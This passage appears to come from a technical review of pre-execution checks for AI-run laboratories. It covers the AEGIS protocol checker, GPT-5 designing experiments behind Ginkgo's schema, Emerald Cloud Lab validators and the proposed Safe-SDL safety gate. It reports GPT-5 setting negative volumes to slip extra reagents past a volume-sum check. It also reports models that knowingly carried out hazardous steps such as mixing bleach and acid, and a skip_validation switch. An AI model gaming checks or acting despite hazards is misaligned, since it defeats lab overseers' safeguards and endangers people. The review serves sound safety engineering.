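Another approach would be to check the command list that Opentrons' analysis produces, which shows the tip handling that the script leaves to a default. The first script becomes one tip pickup followed by 24 transfers. A short program could record what each tip has touched and reject the protocol if a tip that has touched template reaches the control. Somebody would have to declare which wells hold template, but the program wouldn't need a language model. Setty and colleagues did not test this approach, so their results don't show that a language model is necessary for finding reused tips. A language model is probably more useful for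 rules about missing steps, because software can satisfy those rules in many different ways.

### Twenty-two rules and a language model

The first layer of AEGIS has 22 rules. Each rule has an identifier, a statement in plain English, a severity level and a list of the assays it applies to. Some also list features to look for in the code. The rules cover contamination, the order of steps, missing steps, and liquids that come from or go to the wrong place.

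AEGIS sends a language model one request containing the rules, a description of Opentrons' commands and the protocol's source code. The model identifies the assay, judges each rule, lists the wells affected by any violation, and returns pass or fail. The description of the commands explains how `new_tip` works, so the model does not have to rely on its training for this. A laboratory can add a new kind of assay by editing only the rules file.

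All five models in the tests identified the assay correctly in all 24 protocols, using the code's structure, the variable names and the comments. Identifying the assay would be harder if a script called its tubes `tube_1` to `tube_24`. Comments in AI-written code are also weak evidence, because they describe what the code was supposed to do. A laboratory could avoid some of this guesswork by requiring each protocol to declare its assay and control wells.

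### Twenty-four protocols

The benchmark has 11 protocols that Setty and colleagues took from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library, and 13 with one planted error each. During testing, the models flagged two of the tutorials, and Setty and colleagues agreed that both reused a tip wrongly. They therefore published an adjusted score that counts 15 protocols as faulty and 9 as correct.

The score is F1, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms:

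```
F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)
```

A checker that catches all 15 faulty protocols and raises one false alarm scores 30/31, or 0.97. The table gives the adjusted results and includes an added row for a checker that rejects everything.

| Checker | Faulty protocols caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 9) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with o4-mini, Nemotron-3 Ultra or Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 1 | 0.97 |
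| Rules with GPT-4o | 15 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Rules with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 alone | 15 | 3 | 0.91 |
| o4-mini alone | 14 | 6 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, Nemotron-3 Ultra or Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 15 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Reject every protocol | 15 | 9 | 0.77 |
| Pattern matching alone | 10 | 2 | 0.74 |

Every model caught all 13 planted errors, with or without the rules, so nearly all the difference between them is in false alarms. Without the rules, three of the five models rejected eight of the nine correct protocols, which is hardly better than rejecting everything. This is only partly visible in F1, which doesn't count correct protocols that were accepted.

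The entry of 14 for o4-mini follows from its reported F1 of 0.80, which, with six false alarms, requires one miss. Setty and colleagues say that no model missed anything, but no misses would give an F1 of 0.83. The missed protocol was presumably one of the two tutorials.

With the rules, the choice of model mattered much less. Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose weights are public, did as well as the best commercial models, but took about 57 seconds per protocol on a free service, compared with 6 for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4 raised one false alarm, on a script that picked up and dropped each tip with separate commands, which is unusual but safe. Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones tested, and might raise fewer false alarms without the rules than these did.

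### Is one tip for a whole dilution a mistake?

Setty and colleagues do not name the two tutorials, but both are serial dilutions, in which the robot repeatedly dilutes a sample from one well to the next. Opentrons' *Example Protocols* includes a script with the same pattern. A single transfer command moves 30 µL along a row of the plate through 11 dilutions, and because the script doesn't set `new_tip`, the robot uses one tip for all 11.

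Some laboratories deliberately use the same tips throughout a serial dilution. The serial dilution tool in Agilent's *Utility description* lets the user change tips after every step or keep the same ones throughout, and INTEGRA Biosciences, a pipette manufacturer, includes "no tip change" in the settings it recommends for its own robot. The tip moves from strong to weak solutions, so residue makes each well slightly too concentrated. Mixing in each well rinses some of the residue out of the tip. Whether the remaining error matters depends on how accurate the dilution has to be.

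If both tutorials count as correct, the best checkers raise three false alarms on 11 correct protocols, and their F1 drops from 0.97 to 0.90. An assay rule can therefore be too strict for one experiment but right for another of the same type, so a laboratory would need to adjust the rules to its own standards.

The same Opentrons page also has a much simpler mistake. In the Flex version of the dilution script, one command specifies `source` twice and omits the destination. Python can't run a file with a repeated argument like this, so the most basic syntax check would find it.

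### "Never misses a real bug"

Setty and colleagues conclude that the first layer sometimes rejects correct code but "never misses a real bug". Their benchmark can't support the second claim because each planted error broke exactly one written rule, and AEGIS gave the model that rule along with the code. Elsewhere, they describe the test more accurately as a measure of rule coverage and say it does not show whether AEGIS can detect arbitrary errors.

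The sample is also small. Thirteen errors that break one rule each can test at most 13 of the 22 rules. A checker that missed one error in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time, so even a checker with a fairly high miss rate could get a perfect score. In another test, Claude Opus found all eight errors planted in three protocols, plus a case of contamination that those errors would cause. This shows that the model doesn't stop at the first problem, but these errors were also planted.

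An error that no rule covers could be just as damaging. If a PCR protocol specified 3 heating cycles instead of 30, each DNA molecule would yield at most eight copies, yet the protocol might not break any rule about contamination, order, missing steps or wrong liquids. Setty and colleagues expect AEGIS to be overcautious where its rules are incomplete, because models with no rules rejected too much. But they tested the models only with all the rules or none, and a model given a partial list may treat it as complete.

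In *PhysDox*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this concern. They asked six models to judge plans for measuring signals from the body, and in one condition added a report from software that checked some of the physical limits. The report reduced the average false-alarm rate from 23% to 14%, but it also reduced the average share of fatal flaws that the models classified as fatal from 59% to 54%. The comparison with AEGIS is loose because the report gave results rather than rules.

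### Language models as reviewers

Larger tests have found that language models miss many errors in protocols. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) used 2,649 short biology protocols, about half of them with errors, to compare general-purpose models with a small model they had trained for the task.

| Checker | Faulty protocols flagged | Correct protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
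| Claude-sonnet-5 | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| BioPRM, the trained checker | 80% | 9% |

In a laboratory where most protocols are correct, these rates would produce very different numbers of false alarms. If 10 protocols out of 100 were faulty, GPT-6-luna would catch seven or eight and stop about 38 correct ones. BioPRM would catch eight and stop about eight correct ones. A scientist could reasonably look into BioPRM's 16 alarms, but probably not GPT-6-luna's 46, most of which would be false.

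BioPRM had an advantage because the same process produced its training examples and the test. Language models helped create the errors in both, and no protocol had more than seven steps. BioPRM may do worse on mistakes that people or AI agents make in longer protocols.

BioPRM was weakest on what Shao and colleagues call state errors, in which a step needs an object or condition that earlier steps haven't provided. It located and correctly classified only 49% of them. RABIT's preconditions or a simulator can detect an error of this type, such as a closed thermocycler lid. Laboratories therefore have good reason to leave such errors to conventional software and use a language model for checks that are harder to write as code.

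The models tested in *PhysDox* often treated complete plans as feasible even when they weren't. One plan for monitoring a person's vital signs by radar had suitable hardware, signal processing and reference measurements, but it put a 5 mm aluminum plate between the radar and the person, which would block the signal. Experts labeled the 683 plans in the main test. The best overall setup, which took a vote over three answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, failed to classify 20% of the fatal flaws as fatal. In most of those cases it flagged a problem but rated it minor, so a safety gate that blocks only serious faults would let those plans through.

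When all three repeated answers matched, the verdict was right 80% of the time, compared with 46% otherwise. A laboratory could send cases where the answers differ to a person, although one unanimous verdict in five would still be wrong.

Naming an error is also easier than fixing it. In their work on LabCompiler, Li and colleagues tested models on 2,000 protocols with planted errors. Claude Opus 5 named the right type of error in 79% of cases with a wrong parameter or reagent, but in only 47% of those with an ambiguous instruction. Its repairs scored between 25 and 61 out of 100, depending on the type of error. Every protocol in the test was faulty, so the test could not measure false alarms.

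Li and colleagues also collected 259 protocols with real mistakes, written by teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. LabCompiler identified the type of error in 54% of them, and in 77% when it had notes from earlier repairs. Those notes came from planted errors in other protocols, so notes on artificial mistakes helped with real ones. Even with the notes, the repairs scored an average of only 56 out of 100.

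Changing a protocol for a new purpose is similarly hard. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% when asked to make such changes, and the other eight models scored between 34% and 47%. If a checker rejects a protocol and a model rewrites it, the new version needs every check again, including those the old version passed.

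### Failures that begin during the run

Even a protocol with no mistakes can fail because an air bubble enters the tip, some liquid stays behind after dispensing, or the pipette fails to pick up a tip. These events are not in the code, so a check before the run cannot find them. Unlike the OT-2, expensive liquid handlers from Hamilton and Tecan monitor the pressure in the pipette while it draws and dispenses.

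The second layer of AEGIS monitors the OT-2 with a webcam. Software crops the image around the pipette tip at four points in each transfer: drawing the liquid, moving, dispensing, and just after dispensing. A statistical model built from 26 normal transfers then measures how unusual each new sequence looks.

On recorded images, this model caught 23 of 36 planted failures (64%). It also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells (60%), so at this threshold an alarm is very weak evidence that a transfer failed. Its F1 was 0.71, below the 0.88 it would have scored by flagging every well. The model's underlying scores separate failed from normal transfers better than its alarms do, so a different threshold could help.

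Detection depended on how much liquid was left in the tip. The software caught all three cases where the pipette dispensed only a quarter of its liquid, but just one of three where it dispensed three quarters. It detected one of six air bubbles. With a smaller 20 µL pipette, whose tip takes up fewer pixels, it caught only 31% of failures.

For live runs, Setty and colleagues added a second stage. The statistical model selects suspicious wells, and Claude Opus 4.7 looks at pictures of them and decides whether to pause the robot. The researchers planted one failure in each run and repeated each condition five times.

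| Failure and liquid | Suspicious wells sent to Claude | All wells sent to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip, red dye | 5 of 5 | not tested |

Sending every well to Claude helps when colored liquid remains in the tip, but not when the pipette has drawn nothing, because the tip should look empty after dispensing anyway. It also raises the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33.

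The water result matters most for the PCR preparation because its template solutions are normally colorless and the robot adds only 5 µL at a time. A camera at the side can barely detect clear liquid in a clear tip. Setty and colleagues suggest photographing the plate from above after the run. This would reveal an underfilled well too late to correct it, but its data could still be excluded.

The delay before a pause limits what the camera can prevent. AEGIS needs about 9.5 seconds after a failed dispense to request a pause, and the robot stopped after 13.3 seconds on average. In the test protocols, it stopped while discarding the tip, before moving to another well. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the robot can reach the next well in under 5 seconds, so the error may spread before the robot stops.

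## GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks: validating AI-designed experiments in a cloud laboratory

AEGIS reviews robot scripts after they are written. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided much of that review by not letting their model write robot scripts. In a project they published in February 2026, GPT-5 specified the contents of each well in a structured record, and people wrote the protocols that moved the liquid.

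The project used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells. The reaction mixture contains lysate (the contents of broken-up cells), DNA that encodes the protein, and ingredients such as salts and energy sources. GPT-5 designed the mixtures. Robots in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, which users control remotely through software, prepared them and measured how much of a green fluorescent protein each one produced. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that six rounds covered more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates and cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result.

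### Checking a design record

Schema validation compares a data record with a schema, which is a formal description of what a valid record contains. Suppose a laboratory accepts designs for a small plate with 12 wells, and an AI model submits this one, with volumes in nanoliters:

```
plate:     demo-1
sample A:  wells 4   glucose 400   ribose 1200   water 9400
sample B:  wells 3   glucose 800   honey 1200    water 9500
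controls:  0
```

| Rule | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Every required field is present | passes | passes |
| Every reagent is on the laboratory's list | passes | fails, because honey is not listed |
| The volumes add up to 11,000 nL | passes | fails, because they add up to 11,500 nL |
| Each sample fills four wells | passes | fails, because it fills three |

The plate as a whole also fails because the schema requires four control wells. The software can report all four faults at once, whereas a simulator that stops at the first error would need several runs to find them.

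### The rules for a 384-well plate

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the real schema in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They wrote it with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, and it has three levels. The plate level covers the layout, reserved columns, and the number and position of controls. The sample level checks that each mixture appears in the required number of wells. The reagent level checks that every ingredient is available and its volume is allowed.

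Each 384-well plate had 78 mixtures in four wells each, which took up 312 wells. The first three columns, another 48 wells, held purified protein for calibration. That left 24 wells for controls.

GPT-5 could choose the contents of only 11 µL of each 20 µL reaction. The rest was 5 µL of lysate, 2 µL of DNA solution and 2 µL of a standard buffer. The released code, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes a sample record with 17 ingredients whose volumes add up to exactly 11,000 nL (11 µL).

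Only designs that passed validation could run, according to R&D World. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed in each round because some failed validation, but they do not report how many failed. They also had to choose among the valid designs, so the number of failures can't be inferred from the surplus. In the first three rounds, a second language model critiqued and scored the valid designs. The best mixtures came from both high- and low-scoring designs, so it is unclear whether this review helped.

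Smith and colleagues also do not say whether GPT-5 received the errors from a rejected design and tried to repair it. From the fourth round on, the model had access to a computer and the schema, so it could have tested designs before submitting them.

A comment in the released example mentions a `skip_validation` option that permits a plate with one sample, which is convenient for a demonstration. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 misused it, but as with PyLabRobot's trackers, the laboratory still has to run the final check itself, where the model cannot turn it off.

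### Two faulty plates that passed

Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds. The robots had already run both plates by then.

In the first, GPT-5 tried to overwrite the fixed 2 µL of buffer to make room for more of the other reagents. The planned total stayed at 20 µL, but the actual total was higher. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, gives a slightly different account in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Jiao recalls that GPT-5 set the volume of water to a negative number to fit in as many new reagents as possible. Both accounts probably describe the same plate, because in both the wells had too much liquid.

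A design with a negative volume can pass a check on the total. For example, 12,500 nL of reagents and −1,500 nL of water add up to the required 11,000 nL. The robot cannot dispense a negative volume, so the well would receive 12,500 nL, making the whole reaction 21.5 µL instead of 20 µL. A rule that every volume must be zero or more would catch this.

Scientific American reports that technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway at the larger volume, but Smith and colleagues list it among the flaws they discovered afterwards. In either case, the design had passed the schema's checks, and the team updated the schema to prevent a repeat.

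The second flaw came from GPT-5's own code, which divided by a million instead of a thousand to convert nanoliters to microliters. Every well received only glucose and ribose from the reagents GPT-5 could choose. The wells lacked the building blocks of RNA, which the reaction needs to turn the DNA's instructions into protein, so the plate produced none.

A stricter schema could require all four of the usual building blocks, AMP, CMP, GMP and UMP, in every mixture. That rule would have stopped the faulty plate, but it would also have rejected the cheapest mixture in the project, which contained guanine and ribose instead of GMP. Assay rules are harder to write when the purpose of the experiment is to find out which ingredients are necessary.

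Two of the 480 plates were faulty, a rate of about 0.4%, which is low for a model that had to specify 78 mixtures on each plate. Smith and colleagues credit the schema with part of the low rate. But without the number of rejected designs, nobody can tell how many mistakes GPT-5 made or what share of them the schema caught. The count also includes only flaws that somebody noticed, and a wrong volume within the limits might look like a mixture that worked badly.

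### The work people still did

Some early plates passed validation but gave unreliable data. The schema could confirm that a volume of tyrosine was allowed, for example, but not that the tyrosine was still dissolved. In the first round, the standard deviation in protein output among wells with the same mixture could exceed 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand. They diluted some so that the robot could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to keep ingredients dissolved. The typical variation on a plate then fell to 17%.

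Most reactions were supposed to incubate for 20 hours, but some incubated for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times and reports of liquid-handling errors so that it could account for them.

People prepared the lysate, DNA and stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the robots. Six people monitored the laboratory remotely. Others wrote the software and, partway through the project, improved the DNA and lysate. Even the 40% saving comes from follow-up reactions that people prepared by hand in 2 mL tubes. People also set the objective and the "experimental guardrails", according to Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty, quoted in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

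Automation did most of the repetitive work and GPT-5 made most of the detailed design choices, but people were available whenever a design or a reagent caused problems. The project is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could run such a laboratory without people.

### Why a narrow menu is easier to check

Unlike a Python protocol, a design record for this project is a list of names and numbers. Software can test every rule on every value without running anything, and the result does not depend on a future measurement. The theorem that sound checks of general-purpose code must raise false alarms therefore doesn't apply.

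Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for Catalyst, the software that controls the robots. If the PCR preparation described earlier worked the same way, an AI model would choose only the samples and volumes. It could not select the wrong pipette, leave the thermocycler's lid shut or reuse a contaminated tip, because the fixed protocol would set those details. The schema could catch the shortage of master mix by adding up the volumes for all 24 wells, but not a swapped tube.

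The fixed protocol needs especially careful testing. If a person had written the tip mistake into it, every plate would have a contaminated control, however good the AI model's designs were. But a laboratory can test one protocol thoroughly and then use it for hundreds of designs. When a model writes a new script each time, testing every script that thoroughly is impractical.

In AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI agent instead writes the protocol for a robot, and a language model checks it against a list of criteria. R&D World reports that the final version loaded its instructions successfully for four experiments, with occasional problems on a more complicated fifth, and that the robot fully executed two of the five. These tests are too small and too different from Ginkgo's for a direct comparison, but they show how much an agent has to get right when it also controls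 the hardware instructions.

Restricting GPT-5 to a list of reagents also limited what it could discover. It suggested more than 20 reagents that were not on the list. People bought those they could find and added them in later rounds, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested were not commercially available, so they went untested.

This process let people consider each new reagent before GPT-5 could use it. They also chose the DNA, which encoded the same fluorescent protein in all six rounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the preprint names no specific biosecurity measures. The fixed DNA was itself a substantial safeguard in these rounds, since no choice of salts or sugars would have made the reaction produce a toxin.

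### Emerald Cloud Lab's validity functions

Emerald Cloud Lab offers remote users a much wider choice of experiments. Frezza and Kleinbaum (2026) report in *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* that the lab's programming language, Symbolic Lab Language, supports over 400 models of instrument and had been used to run more than a million protocols by 2025. A user chooses a type of experiment and fills in its options, and can call a function to test whether the request is valid before submitting it. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Validating Experiments* lists about 100 of these functions, and nearly every one applies to only one type of experiment.

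One of them covers high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture by pushing it through a packed column with a changing blend of liquids. An example given for Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentHPLCQ* is a blend whose percentages add up to more than 100%, such as 70% of one liquid and 40% of another. Each percentage would be acceptable alone, so the function has to check them together.

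Other checks use the laboratory's own records. In Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentMeasureVolumeQ*, a request to measure a sample's volume causes an error if the laboratory has discarded the sample, if its container is empty, or if the chosen method cannot measure that container. A check on the request's format alone would miss these faults. A discarded sample, for example, still has a correctly written identification number.

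The software adjusts some requests instead of rejecting them. If a user specifies a volume more precisely than the laboratory can measure, the software rounds it and issues a warning. Emerald Cloud Lab also has a message telling users that the software has changed their sampling rate to the nearest available value. A scientist can decide whether the change matters, but an AI agent that checks only whether a request is valid could miss the change and later analyze the data as if the experiment had used the original setting.

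A lab that offers many kinds of experiments also needs broad limits on their settings. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentAcousticLiquidHandling* lets users incubate samples beforehand at −20 to 500 °C, for between one minute and 72 hours. Those limits would allow an hour at 200 °C, which would destroy a protein sample, although another test might reject the request because of its container or instrument. Ginkgo could set much tighter limits because its schema covered only one kind of reaction.

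Emerald's documentation gives examples of the errors its functions detect, but no counts of errors caught, errors missed or false alarms. Readers therefore cannot judge from it how well the checks work on requests from AI agents.

### AI agents as customers

Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside researchers on March 2, 2026, with prices starting at $39 per run. K-Dense, which wrote the PyLabRobot guide for agents, also provides instructions and code that let Anthropic's Claude submit jobs to the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab (Claude Skill)* classifies this as community software rather than a Ginkgo product.

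The agent again chooses from a short menu. Claude Marketplaces' *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* lists three options: a $39 test of whether a cell-free reaction can make a protein, a $199 set of experiments to improve production, and a service that turns pictures into patterns of fluorescent bacteria. As in the GPT-5 project, the agent doesn't have to write robot commands.

For the $39 test, however, the customer supplies the genetic sequence. skills.sh's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab* lists a maximum length of 1,800 base pairs, enough to encode a protein of about 600 amino acids. Software can easily enforce that limit, but many toxins are shorter than that, so checking the length does not replace screening what the sequence encodes.

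Customers can also describe an experiment in ordinary language. Ginkgo Bioworks says that an AI agent called EstiMate assesses whether the laboratory's more than 70 instruments can run it, and quotes a price. Ordinary language brings back some of the ambiguity that a schema removes. The agent could remedy this by turning the description into a structured record, asking the customer to confirm the values it filled in, and then applying fixed rules to the record before the laboratory accepts the order.

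## Safe-SDL: pre-execution checks as a safety gate

Ginkgo's laboratory runs only designs that pass its schema, but users can skip or override many of the other checks described so far. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal published in February by researchers in China, would make such checks compulsory by keeping every command from an AI system away from the hardware until separate software had approved it. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) had already argued that these laboratories would need safeguards against serious accidents as they took on more kinds of chemistry.

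Safe-SDL starts from the "syntax-to-safety gap", the difference between a command that a machine can read and one that is safe to carry out. For example, a reactor could accept both a command to add all of a catalyst at once and a command to add it drop by drop over 30 minutes, but adding it all at once may release heat faster than the reactor can remove it.

The safety gate would sit between the AI planner and the equipment controllers, in software called the safety kernel. Keeping the kernel small should make it practical to formally verify, meaning to prove mathematically that its code meets its specification. The proof would not cover the planner, the device drivers or the network, or show that the specification lists the right hazards.

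### The operating domain as a set of inequalities

The kernel needs a definition of safe conditions. *Safe-SDL* borrows one from self-driving cars, whose designers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself. For a laboratory, let x be a list of everything the software records about the current state, such as temperatures, volumes and positions. Each safety requirement becomes a function c_i that is zero or negative when the requirement is met. The operating domain is the set of states that meet all m requirements:

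```
C = { x : c_i(x) ≤ 0  for i = 1, ..., m }
```

Suppose a 100 mL flask stands on a hotplate and its contents must stay at or below 80 °C. If T is the temperature in °C and V is the volume in mL, the constraints are c₁(x) = T − 80 and c₂(x) = V − 100. At 65 °C and 120 mL, c₁ is −15 and c₂ is 20. The flask is cool enough but too full, and a single positive value puts the state outside the domain.

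Yes-or-no conditions can be written in the same form. For the thermocycler with the shut lid, let a be 1 when the robot arm is inside and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 when the lid is open and 0 otherwise. The constraint c₃(x) = a − d is positive only when the arm is inside and the lid is shut.

The constraints cannot detect a hazard that depends on a variable missing from x. For example, if the software records the flask's temperature but not its pressure, a sealed flask can burst while every c_i is negative.

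### Six phases, from request to confirmation

*Safe-SDL* models its approval process on database transactions. A bank transfer, for example, either completes or leaves both accounts unchanged. *Safe-SDL* calls its version CRUTD, after the first five phases in the table.

| Phase | What the software does | In the PCR preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Create | logs the request and the reasoning behind it | fill 24 wells, then run the thermocycler |
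| Read | locks the equipment and materials, and records their state | reserves the tube, plate, robot and thermocycler |
| Undergo | simulates the whole change in a digital twin | the tube runs short and the arm meets a shut lid |
| Test | compares the simulated states with the constraints | rejects the request |
| Do | sends the commands and monitors the sensors | starts only after a corrected request passes |
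| Confirm | compares the result with the target and releases the locks | checks that the plate is in place and the lid has closed |

The simulation covers the whole path as well as the end point. A heater set to 75 °C might overshoot to 85 °C before settling, and a check on the final temperature alone would miss the overshoot.

The comparison with databases no longer holds when something fails partway, because a robot cannot take template back out of a well the way a database can restore an old balance. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up from an overlapping group, addresses this more directly. It proposes marking irreversible operations so that the software can require a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries.

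Each command also has an identifier so that the software can recognize duplicates. Without one, a lost message could spoil an experiment. If the robot dispenses 45 µL of master mix but its reply never arrives, the software may repeat the command, causing the robot to dispense another 45 µL and bring the total to 90 µL.

### Limits that act during the run

A control barrier function adds protection while the equipment is working. It measures the distance to a limit and restricts how fast that distance may shrink. For the flask, let h = 80 − T. The controller enforces

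```
dh/dt ≥ −γh,   which means   dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)
```

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the flask may warm by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, by 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. When the AI system asks for 3 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller reduces the rate to 2 °C, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment has enough control over the temperature. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, no permitted command will keep the flask below 80 °C, so the simulation has to detect that case beforehand. The method also needs an accurate thermometer.

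Zhang and colleagues instead specify a monitor that tracks temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware. It would stay active while a reaction cools or incubates and block further commands if a sensor reading was out of date.

### Built, tested and proposed

*Safe-SDL* proposes a design, and the first version of the paper leaves results from real deployments to later versions. In its main example, which involves a catalyst, a simulation predicts a temperature rise to 300 °C, the kernel rejects the command, and the AI system switches to slow addition. The paper presents this as a documented intervention but does not identify the reaction, so it is safer to treat the case as an illustration.

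The platform it cites, described in *UniLabOS* (2025), is real open-source laboratory software. Its developers demonstrated it in four settings, including a liquid-handling workstation and an organic synthesis platform. It can simulate movements before sending them, and it checks that a device is free. But in UniLabOS, "CRUTD" stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on records of materials, so running UniLabOS successfully does not test the six phases in the table.

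In October, Zhang and colleagues still described Safe-SDL as a proposed gate. They had built a control engine, connections to devices and a log of commands and events, but had not yet collected safety statistics, so the benefit of the complete design is unknown. They plan to measure how often constraints are violated, what share of hazardous and normal actions the gate blocks, and how long the laboratory takes to reach a safe state after a fault.

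Two systems from autumn 2026 provide evidence from real instruments: Google's digital twin VERID and Liu and colleagues' measurement agent at the University of Toronto. VERID's simulation gate draws explicitly on Safe-SDL, but neither system has all the protections that Safe-SDL describes.

### How often models act unsafely

*Safe-SDL* argues that a gate is necessary because AI models cannot be trusted to recognize laboratory hazards. It relies on results from *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text questions correctly, but none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a scenario.

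Those models are old, and the newer scores come from other tests. GPT-5.2 averaged 76.4% on the multiple-choice questions in *LABSHIELD* (2026). *LabOPBench* (2026) has 21 questions on experimental safety and gives each model two scores. GPT-5.5 got 43% and 51%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 33% and 41%. With only 21 questions, one answer changes a score by almost five percentage points.

In *SayDo*, the most relevant recent test, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. Six of the 11 tasks take place in a laboratory, and Alt adapted four of those from LabSafety Bench. Each model first described in a chat what a robot should do, and in the last of six settings it controlled a simulated robot arm.

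| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11% to 31% across all settings | 11% to 31% across all settings |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

In one task, the models had to make a buffer from two stock bottles that turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed. The models went ahead with the task in 4 of 60 chats and 19 of 60 runs with the simulated arm.

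In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the hazard before acting. In some of these, it acted after a simulated supervisor insisted. A rule in the gate against mixing bleach with acid would apply even if a supervisor insisted, which is a stronger argument for Safe-SDL than the old benchmark scores. The results also show that the best models are much safer than those *Safe-SDL* considered, though 10% would still be a high rate for a laboratory that runs unattended.

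The test's results are limited because each task used one fixed arrangement of objects and the models worked at a low reasoning setting. The safest models were sometimes too cautious in scenes without a hazard. Even high scores would not be enough to certify a model for autonomous work, and *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark for chemistry laboratories, warns against treating its own results that way.

### A tube with the wrong contents

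The fifth fault in the PCR preparation is a tube whose contents don't match the file. No analysis of the file can find this fault, because the file is the same whether the tubes are right or wrong. A program that reads only the file must give the same result in both cases, so it will either miss the fault or also reject the correct preparation.

Simulation does not help, because the digital twin takes the tube's contents from the same record. The gate needs a measurement from the laboratory. *Safe-SDL* lists misidentified materials among the incidents that self-driving laboratories have reported, and recommends that independent sensors agree before any safety-critical step.

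| Measurement | Two tubes swapped on the deck | Tube filled from the wrong bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode on each tube | found, if the robot scans every position | missed, unless somebody scanned the bottle during filling |
| Weighing | found only if the weights differ | found only if the density or amount differs |
| Camera | found if the labels or colors differ | found if the colors differ |

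A barcode identifies the tube rather than the liquid in it. Weighing can help identify the liquid when its density is distinctive. One milliliter of concentrated sulfuric acid weighs about 1.84 g and the same volume of water about 1 g, so a balance easily distinguishes them. PCR master mix is mostly water, so a small volume error could hide the difference in weight between the two. Weighing is better at detecting a wrong amount. A tube with 900 µL of master mix instead of 1,130 µL is about 0.23 g too light.

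For the PCR, a good arrangement would be to scan the bottle and the tube together when somebody fills the tube, and to weigh the tube before and after. The gate would reject any tube without that record, and the robot would scan the tubes again on the deck. This covers both mistakes in the table, but not a bottle that arrived with the wrong label.

A control in the experiment can also reveal that, but only afterwards. If the master mix tube held plain water, all 24 wells would stay negative, which looks the same as 23 negative samples and a clean control. A well with DNA known to work would expose the problem, because that well should turn positive.

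### Changes after approval

The gate's approval is valid only for the state of the laboratory at the time of the check. Suppose the gate approves the PCR preparation at 9:00, when the tube holds 1,130 µL, exactly enough for 24 wells and 50 µL of dead volume. At 9:30 another protocol takes 100 µL from the same tube. When the PCR preparation starts at 10:00, the mix runs out after 21 wells, although both protocols were correct when the gate checked them.

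A lock on the tube from approval to completion would prevent this. But it restricts only software that requests permission, so a person can still take the tube or close a lid. Liquid can also evaporate and an enzyme can warm up while the protocol waits. The gate therefore has to check the state again just before it sends the commands. VERID lets an agent test a block of commands at any time, then tests it again against the current digital twin when the agent submits it to run. Delley and colleagues point out that the code alone cannot show whether a command is safe, because that depends on the state of the equipment.

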